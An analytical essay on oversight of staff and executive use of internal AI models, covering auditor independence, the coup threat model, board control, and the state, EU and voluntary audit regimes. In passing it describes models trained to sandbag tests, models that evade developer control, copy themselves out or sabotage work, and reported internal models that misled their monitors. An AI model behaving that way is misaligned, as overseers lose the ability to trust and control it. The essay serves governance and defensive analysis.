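The best evidence on how an auditor's independence affects the results comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain polluting plants there must have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant traditionally chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high readings could expect to lose the client.

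Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They picked about half of the plants at random for a new system:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, so the plant could not reward or punish the result.
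- Independent technical staff returned to a random sample of plants to repeat the auditors' measurements, a procedure called a back-check.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors, who reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust). The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if the auditors were inventing numbers that would pass.

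Under the new system, auditors reported readings 50% to 70% higher and were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once became more honest only at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors. This is relevant to Schuett's worry that internal audit depends on the people involved, because the same people did very different work when somebody else chose and paid them.

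The plants responded by cutting emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters. The regulator reserved its toughest penalties, such as closure, for extreme cases, so these plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report.

The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so it cannot tell a company which of them to copy first. All of them have a plausible equivalent at an AI developer:

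| In Gujarat | At an AI developer | Weakness of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A lottery decides which reviewer reads a session or audits a team | Few people may have clearance for the most sensitive logs |
| Central payment | The board sets the auditors' budget and pay for several years ahead | The money still comes from the company |
| Back-checks | A second reviewer rereads a random sample without knowing the first verdict | No instrument can measure intent |
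| Pay for accuracy | Bonuses depend on how much planted misuse a reviewer finds | Reviewers may flag too much unless false accusations count against them |

Back-checks are the easiest of these to copy. If a reviewer wrongly clears ten sessions to protect a friend, and a colleague rereads a random 20% of everything the reviewer clears, the colleague has an 89% chance of seeing at least one of the ten (1 − 0.8^10). If the reviewer wrongly clears only one session, the chance is 20%, which might still deter the reviewer.

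The hardest part to copy is the regulator, which was independent of both the plants and the auditors and could close a plant. Inside a company, the auditor may report to a friend of the person being audited or, in the worst case, to that person.

### Why leaders are the hardest case

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a few people could use advanced AI to seize power. One danger it discusses is exclusive access, when a small group has far better AI than anyone else. If everyone had equally capable AI, people could keep one another in check. The authors think a small group could gain exclusive access in several steps.

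The number of leading developers may shrink as costs rise or if a government merges their projects. A company whose AI speeds up its own research could also pull far ahead, and a lead of a few months over the public would then mean a large difference in capability.

The company may then restrict access internally. The more dangerous a model's skills in hacking or weapons design, the stronger the reasons for keeping it from most employees. But those restrictions may not apply to the chief executive, who could demand unrestricted and unmonitored use on the grounds that it saves time or reduces legal liability. If AI systems come to do most of the research, the human researchers who would have noticed such use may no longer be there.

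Leaders could also conceal how capable their AI is. Forethought observed in April 2025 that no rule required companies to disclose publicly what their internal models could do. A leader might have a model trained to perform badly in tests but well for its owner. Auditors would then be looking for misuse of a system without knowing what it could do, probably with weaker AI tools than the person they were investigating.

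An executive can also obstruct an audit in simpler ways that don't require advanced AI. All seven steps of an audit, from the record to the follow-up, depend on people who work for the company. The executive can cut the auditors' budget, declare a project too secret for them to see, or replace the head of audit with someone more agreeable.

The argument about coups depends on AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as military planning, which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar say was far beyond what existed when they wrote. What is known about internal use also only partly matches their scenario. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview broadly for six weeks before the company announced it, so the company's leaders did not have exclusive access. Outsiders did not know what the model could do, but hundreds or thousands of employees could have found out.

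Anthropic has reduced the number of people with standing access to its most sensitive systems. This is sensible protection against thieves and disloyal engineers, but it also leaves fewer people in a position to notice an executive's misuse. Forethought proposes sharing even dangerous capabilities with several independent groups, such as auditors and government institutes, while monitoring how each group uses them. That is probably the right compromise, though every additional group is another possible source of a leak.

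### Testing the remedies

A hypothetical case shows how the proposed remedies might work. A chief executive wants to use a new internal model that can break into most government networks. Few people know the model exists. The executive asks the security team to switch off logging for the account, and explains that the company's lawyers worry about having to hand transcripts to a court.

If the head of internal audit reports straight to the board, the executive can't quietly suppress a finding that logging is off. The remedy still depends on directors who are willing to act and able to prevail. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all the employees threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board. A law firm's review later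 concluded that his conduct had not required his removal. The case shows that directors' legal power over a leader can be hard to use if the staff side with the leader, though the dispute was not about misuse of a model. The directors had published almost no evidence for their decision, and an auditor's documented finding would have given them some to show the staff.

Stix and colleagues propose two bodies. An Internal Deployment Team would do the technical monitoring, and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would supervise decisions about who may use highly advanced models inside the company and on what terms. In the hypothetical case, the team would see that an account had stopped producing logs, and the board would decide whether to allow it. A dedicated board would know far more about model access than ordinary directors, who also have to deal with the company's finances, pay and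 strategy. But if the chief executive appoints its members, this expertise would not make oversight any more independent. At least some members should be people the executive can't appoint or dismiss.

Requiring approval from several people is another safeguard, and the lesson from Gujarat applies to it too. Suppose switching off a log requires approval from two of ten eligible people, and two of the ten would approve anything the chief executive asked for. If the executive can choose the approvers, they will choose those two and succeed every time. If a lottery picks the approvers, the chance of drawing both is 1 in 45, or about 2%. The lottery helps much less if the executive can also pressure the other eight, for instance because they all depend on the same person for promotion.

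The company can also put the logs out of management's reach. An outside custodian could hold an encrypted copy that the company cannot delete early, and the board's own lawyers could hold one of the two keys needed to read it. The custodian would learn nothing about the company's research, and an executive could not destroy the evidence. This would still miss any use that is never logged, such as when an executive has a trusted engineer run a copy of the model on separate machines.

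Records of computing power might reveal some of that. Forethought recommends that developers tell trusted outsiders who is using AI systems, for what, and with how much computing power. If the data centre's meters show 100,000 hours of chip time in a week and the logs account for only 90,000, auditors should ask about the rest. This comparison would make it hard to secretly train a new model, but a few evenings of conversation with an existing model would use too little chip time to be noticed.

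Forethought also suggests configuring AI systems to alert independent people when somebody asks for help with a coup. This would catch a careless leader, but a careful one would use a version of the model without the alert. The company would therefore need to protect the alert in the same way as the log.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar concede that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards. They still think the safeguards would reduce the risk substantially, because most people who might abuse power are opportunists who would never begin if the first step were difficult. Removing a safeguard that works well and imposes little burden is also harder to justify to colleagues. This argument is persuasive within limits, and it suggests that auditors should report every request for an exemption from logging to the board on the day it arrives, whatever the reason given. In the hypothetical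 case, the directors would then learn about the executive's request before the first unlogged session.

None of this deals with a board that supports the misuse. A chief executive and directors who agreed to use a model against a political opponent could approve every exemption properly and record it in the minutes, and only someone outside the company could stop them. The CIA's inspector general faced the same limit when he reviewed interrogation methods that the agency's leaders had authorised.

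### Who controls Anthropic's board

Anthropic's stock market listing made it possible to see who could overrule its leaders. On 26 October, the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies must submit before they sell shares to the public.

An independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. The seven founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so public investors cannot outvote them. Daniela Amodei, one of the founders, is president and chair of the board, and her brother Dario is chief executive.

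In this arrangement, the trust is the best protection against misuse by leaders, because the founders alone cannot dismiss most of the board. But Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If the staff sided with their leaders, as OpenAI's did in 2023, the trust might lose. Zvi also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

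The trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which excuse such companies from some requirements for independent committees. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominations and governance committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), which carries a Reuters report.

The exemption does not cover the audit committee. Nasdaq requires even controlled companies to have one made up of independent directors, although newly listed companies get time to comply. The committee appoints the outside accountants and must give employees a way to complain confidentially about accounting and auditing. But its required duties concern the company's finances, so an executive's misuse of a helpful-only model could fall outside them. Nasdaq also does not require an internal audit function, though the New York Stock Exchange does.

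Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members at the time of the filing were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither works for Anthropic's management, so the committee would be a natural place to send findings about staff use. It could constrain leaders only if it had the right to examine the founders' use of internal models and if only the board could dismiss the head of audit. Outsiders would learn more from knowing whether those two conditions were met than from knowing that either committee exists.

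### When usage review is turned on critics

Tools that can find a thief can also be used to find an employee who talked to a reporter. OpenAI's security team reportedly uses a special version of ChatGPT to find leakers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, which relays a report by The Information based on one unnamed person, the team gives it the text of a news article about the company. The tool, which has access to internal documents and employees' Slack messages and email, searches for files or channels that contain the published information and lists who could open them.

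It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. The method produces a list of people who had access, which doesn't prove that any of them leaked. If 200 employees could open a document and one of them leaked it, the list will include 199 innocent people, and an investigator may be tempted to start with known critics of the company.

Such a tool could expose employees who are warning about safety. In November 2026, Axios published an article about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, based on more than two dozen sources. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*, the sources described internal models that had hidden how they reached their answers or misled the people monitoring them. Employees also said they feared that leaders would put profit before safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that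 could slow releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. Because the employees remained anonymous, readers cannot judge how representative they are. But the employees might have said nothing if they had expected their employers to trace them.

OpenAI says it dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for mishandling sensitive information, while the three say it was punishing them for speaking out. OpenAI did not say what the information was or how they had mishandled it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The Wall Street Journal had reported that they allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. CBS News' account does not connect the leak-tracing tool with the investigation.

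OpenAI has a serious argument for confidentiality. It says its safety teams see information that requires deep trust, and that colleagues will stop sharing it with them if they expect leaks. Some safety findings would also help attackers or thieves if disclosed, such as instructions for switching off a monitor or a description of an unrepaired flaw. An employee cannot always tell which details are harmless, so a careless disclosure can be dangerous even when it is well meant.

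The argument for safety reporting is that outsiders bear much of the risk and cannot see it. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI monitored its tests. If employees raise a danger internally and executives go ahead anyway, an outside expert may be the only person left who can press the company to reconsider. A company that alone decides what is confidential can also classify evidence of its own failures as confidential.

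Both arguments are sound, and they conflict less than they seem to. A company can forbid employees to publish technical details and still let them take concerns to a named outside body that can keep secrets. But it cannot reasonably let the executives whom a disclosure embarrasses decide whether to search for the person responsible. The FBI requires senior approval for searches about journalists. A developer could similarly require approval from its board, or from a lawyer the board appoints, before anyone searches usage logs, Slack or email to identify a critic. Staff should know the rule in advance, and the system should log each search as carefully as it logs model use.

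Internal auditors could then check whether managers were using review against critics. Suppose a developer has 5,000 employees, 50 of whom raised a safety concern last year, and security staff searched the records of 40 named people, including 8 of the 50. They searched 16% of those who raised concerns and about 0.6% of everyone else, roughly a 25-fold difference. That gap would justify reading the reasons given for the eight searches and asking who requested them. It would not prove retaliation, because people who report safety problems often handle unusually sensitive material.

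## What laws and outside reviewers can check

The AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, like the European Union's code for AI developers, mainly address catastrophic harm. If an internal auditor found that managers search their critics' records far more often than other people's, these state laws would not require the company to publish the finding. The laws do require companies to give governments some information about internal use, and some companies also let outsiders see internal evidence by agreement. Still, most misuse by staff would not be reported to governments or shown to those outsiders.

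### The harm that the state laws cover

The three state laws share much of their wording. The oldest is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act covers models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

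- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evade the control of its developer or user.

An employee who has a helpful-only model explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous could create a risk of the first kind. But if an employee directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, the attack may fall outside the definition because a person supervised the model throughout. The same damage would qualify if an agent did it unsupervised. The definition therefore covers AI that acts alone better than it covers people who misuse AI.

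Smaller misuse clearly falls below the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. An engineer who sells one browser flaw, or runs a private business on an internal model, would rarely cause harm near that scale.

### What developers must tell the states

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A large developer must publish a framework describing how the developer manages catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use, and stops people inside or outside the company from transferring unreleased model weights. The framework must also cover the review of safeguards before the company uses a model "extensively" internally. Kwon and Casper point out that the law doesn't define "extensively", so a company could let several teams use a model for weeks before it considered the use extensive.

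Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The office does not get the underlying evaluation data, and Kwon and Casper note that it cannot independently verify what it receives. The public cannot request the summaries. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, one amendment to the bill removed these assessments from public disclosure. Another cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

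A developer must publish a separate report on a model only when it makes that model available to others. Anthropic would therefore never have to publish one on the "Model 2" that it intends to keep for itself.

California also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around its controls can count before anyone is hurt, but an employee who does the same cannot. If a spy copied a model's weights for a foreign government, this rule would not require a report until somebody was hurt, although other laws might.

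New York and Illinois follow the same pattern with shorter deadlines. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, developers send the summaries to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They need the office's agreement to use a schedule other than quarterly, whereas in California they only have to notify the state. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect on the same day, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), but its requirement to have a framework starts a year later.

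| Law | Who receives the internal-use summaries | Deadline for a critical safety incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

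Only a state's attorney general can sue for these penalties. The main duties apply only to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, so for them a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

In all three states, a large developer also breaks the law if it does not follow its own framework. This rule is the most likely to cover ordinary staff misuse. If a company promised in its framework to log all use of helpful-only models and then stopped logging some of it, the attorney general could sue even if nobody had been harmed. However, the company writes the framework and can leave that promise out. Delaney and colleagues observe that California and New York set no minimum standard for the framework.

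The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that hardly looks for misuse could honestly write that it knows of none. That statement would be harder to defend if the company's managers knew that the monitoring was off.

### What the European code adds

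The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Developers that don't sign, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, have to show compliance in some other way.

Two parts of the code concern staff. Under Commitment 8, signatories agree to decide who oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks the most serious risks. It lists a head of internal audit as one person who could do the checking. The security appendix covers insider threats, with measures that include background checks on people who could reach unreleased model weights and checks of training data for signs of tampering. It also counts models as possible insiders, since a model might copy itself out of the company or sabotage its work.

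These measures protect the model from theft and sabotage. They do much less about people who are allowed to use a helpful-only model and use it for private purposes.

The results go to the European AI Office. According to Delaney and colleagues, signatories must tell the Office how they have used a model, including to develop and oversee other models, and what security measures they have taken. They have between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on its severity. The rules are again weakest for models used only inside the company. Kwon and Casper explain that the detailed report on a model is due when the developer places the model on the market. For an internal model, the main document is the company's general safety framework, and the company itself judges whether a change to the model is important enough to require a new assessment.

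The EU's penalties are much heavier than the American ones. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The fine is for breaking the Act, so a company that fell short of the code could argue that it had complied with the Act by other means.

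### Who can safely tell an outsider

Colleagues may notice misuse that would not appear in any report to a government. SB 53 protects a "covered employee", meaning one who is responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes many safety researchers and probably some members of a usage-review team. It excludes ordinary engineers who see a colleague misusing a tool, though California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report breaches of the law. It also excludes contractors, because the legislature removed them from the bill, according to the same committee analysis. The contractors on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms would therefore have had no protection under this chapter.

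A covered employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a person inside the company who has authority over the employee or the power to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or that it has broken the Act. Reporters and outside safety organisations are not on the list. If the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed did share confidential information with such an organisation, as the company reportedly alleges, this chapter would not have protected that disclosure.

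The protection is fairly strong for the disclosures it covers. The employee has to show only that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. A court can order temporary relief before the case is decided, and it must consider whether the punishment would discourage colleagues from speaking up.

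Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must update the person who made a report every month and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, except any officer or director whom a report accuses. If a reviewer reported that the chief executive had switched off logging, the rest of the board would still hear of it. But the reviewer might not stay anonymous for long, because in a company that records who opens each transcript, only a few people could have known.

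Illinois has nearly the same rules. California's SB 53 already contains the anonymous channel and the monthly updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents both as an advance on California. Illinois does add a ban on retaliation to its general whistleblower law, which helps employees outside the safety teams. New York's Act has no whistleblower provisions. In Europe, Commitment 8 encourages signatories not to retaliate against staff who take concerns about serious risks to the authorities.

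### Audits by an outside firm

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an outside audit. A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The Act limits the audit's compliance check to the section on frameworks, public reports and internal-use summaries, so the check does not cover the whistleblower rules, which are in a different section. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit more broadly, as a check on compliance with the Act's obligations.

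The auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for them have real authority. The company must provide all reasonably necessary material unredacted, but it can require the auditor to read it on site and take no copies. An auditor could probably ask for logs of helpful-only use if the framework relied on them. If the framework never mentioned staff misuse, the company could reply that the logs were not necessary.

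The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The law also requires the company to send state officials the same redacted copy, and redactions still apply if officials ask for access.

In Illinois, the auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. These rules remove some of the faults of the old system in Gujarat, where polluting plants chose and paid their own auditors. But the Illinois developer still chooses its auditor and can choose another one next year, and nobody repeats a sample of the auditor's work to check it. The reforms that made Gujarat's auditors more honest included both random assignment and repeat checks.

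California took a different approach with two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how outside verification organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) dates SB 813's final step into law to 9 September. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the verification organisations "super-auditors", able to judge whether a company does more than the minimum. Both laws seem to regulate auditors without requiring developers to hire one. They may therefore improve voluntary audits, but a company with something to hide can still decline to be audited.

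The White House also wants outside auditors, but without a law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, and that Trump called it "morally binding". A company that ignored it would face embarrassment rather than a fine. The most plausible legal risk is for a company that falsely tells customers it has hired an auditor. It could face a federal complaint of deception, as Uber did over its claim that it monitored its staff's access.

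Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. In early October he put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. It is unclear whether his role includes checking on the signatories, or whether any of them has hired an auditor because of the accord. Anthropic's safety and risk committee might already satisfy the accord's provision about the board.

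### What METR could see

A voluntary review can go deeper than the law requires. METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it disagreed with parts of the company's argument. Such a review is more useful to outsiders than a simple pass because it shows which parts of the argument a well-informed critic found weak.

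However, the reviewer depends on the company for the facts. In the pilot, METR worked mainly from Anthropic's answers, so it could judge whether the conclusion followed from them but had less opportunity to discover that an answer was wrong. For example, a reviewer who accepted a company's statement that it logged all internal use would miss an employee whose use was not logged. To find the gap, the reviewer would have to compare the log with a list of every account that can access a model.

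Redactions are easier for an outside reviewer to judge. A reviewer who has read the redacted passages can tell the public whether they change the conclusion, without revealing them. Reviewers can also state what they left out of their review and why. Delaney and colleagues cite METR's assessment of GPT-5, in which METR said it considered some sabotage tests unnecessary because the model's abilities were too limited.

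Anthropic's August 2026 agreement with METR gives more access than the pilot did, because it includes transcripts and employees. But it covers how Claude models got into outside systems during tests, and Anthropic has announced nothing that extends it to what staff asked models to do for their own purposes.

Embedded evaluators, who would work inside a company for longer, could fill that gap. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to having them when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. It is unclear whether any have started work at either company, or whether they would be allowed to read staff usage logs. An evaluator judging a model's behaviour might see only test results. To find staff misuse, the evaluator would need to choose which sessions to read, including executives'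 sessions, and know which accounts are exempt from logging.

Other dangerous industries have long had similar arrangements. Kwon and Casper mention the American nuclear regulator, whose inspectors work at the plants and see monitoring data in real time. Those inspectors answer to a government agency, whereas a company that invites in an embedded evaluator can also ask the evaluator to leave.

### Reports on insiders that only a regulator reads

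Delaney and colleagues want developers to report on their own staff as a source of risk. Some items in their scheme of means, motive and opportunity are specific enough for a regulator to compare companies. For example, a developer would report how many people have each level of access, including access to the weights of retired models that are still highly capable. It would report whether staff learn to recognise attempts to manipulate or coerce them, and whether they can say in confidence that they think somebody is targeting them. It would also disclose security breaches and how it handled them.

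A helpful-only model is always in scope, and the developer would report every quarter. If something seriously undermined its argument that internal use was safe, the developer would have 14 days to submit a new argument. It would have to present the strongest arguments against its own conclusion and explain any item it left out. Without those explanations, a regulator couldn't tell a deliberate omission from an oversight.

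The authors recommend sending this part to regulators as a confidential annex, because a description of who gets access, how monitoring works and how the company vets people would help a disloyal employee get around these controls. For the same reason, companies rarely publish the results of tests in which specialists try to break into their systems.

The argument for secrecy is sound for technical details, although technical staff may already know much of what the public cannot read. But secrecy also means that nobody outside the regulator can notice a mistake. Journalists cannot compare this year's report with last year's, and a former employee cannot point out that the logging a report describes never existed. Delaney and colleagues accept that the value of such reports depends on whether regulators can assess them. California's summaries go to an agency that usually handles disasters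 such as wildfires and earthquakes.

A company could publish a few totals and keep the methods confidential. The FBI publishes the number of its searches for Americans without explaining how to avoid an audit, and outsiders have used those numbers to question whether compliance really improved. A developer could publish how many people have helpful-only access, how many cases of misuse it confirmed, and how it discovered them. Screening rates, which GovAI wants companies to publish, are a harder case because a low rate might encourage misuse.

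### One engineer's misuse, and who would hear of it

Suppose that in 2028 an engineer has permission to use a helpful-only model for security tests. Over 20 sessions, the engineer uses it to find an unknown flaw in a popular browser, then sells the flaw. The company's reviewers find out four months later and fire the engineer. No one is known to have been harmed. The company is subject to all three state laws and has signed both the EU code and the White House accord.

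| Instrument | Would an outsider hear of it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State incident reports | No | Nobody died or was injured, and the model deceived nobody |
| State summaries of internal-use risk | Probably not | One sale is unlikely to amount to a catastrophic risk |
| EU incident report | Probably not | No serious harm has followed yet |
| Penalty for breaking the framework | Only if the company broke a promise in it | The attorney general must first learn of the breach |
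| Illinois audit | Possibly | The auditor might sample helpful-only use |
| White House accord | Not by right | It gives outsiders no legal claim to the findings |
| Embedded evaluator | Only with access to staff logs | The terms are unclear |
| Annex that Delaney and colleagues propose | A regulator would, in confidence | It covers breaches of security rules, but no law requires this item |

Of the measures the law requires, the Illinois audit has the best chance of catching the engineer. If staff used the helpful-only model in 2,000 sessions that year and the auditor read 50 at random, the chance of picking at least one of the engineer's 20 would be about 40%. The auditor would then have to recognise that a session that looked like ordinary security research was something else. Even if the auditor did, the published report might mention only a weakness in access controls, with the details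 blacked out.

A reviewer who handled the case could tell California's attorney general, but SB 53 would protect that reviewer only if the case pointed to a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. Selling one flaw probably isn't enough by itself. The case might qualify if the developer's framework promised that a second person would approve every session and nobody had approved these. None of these instruments entitles the browser's maker to a warning, although it could repair the flaw if it knew.

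If the company never detected the misuse, it couldn't report it, and the table would be even shorter. Only the auditor's sample and an evaluator with access to the logs would remain.

Suppose the engineer had spent the 20 sessions on making a pathogen more infectious, and the company found out before the engineer had made anything. The case would then concern the kind of catastrophe that the laws describe. The company's next assessment of internal use ought to take account of it, so the three states would probably receive something about it in confidence within a few months. A reviewer who thought managers were ignoring the danger could go to the attorney general with full protection. The incident deadlines would still not apply, not even the 24-hour one, because without actual harm there would have been no critical safety incident. The company would presumably call the police, but these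 three laws would not require it to.
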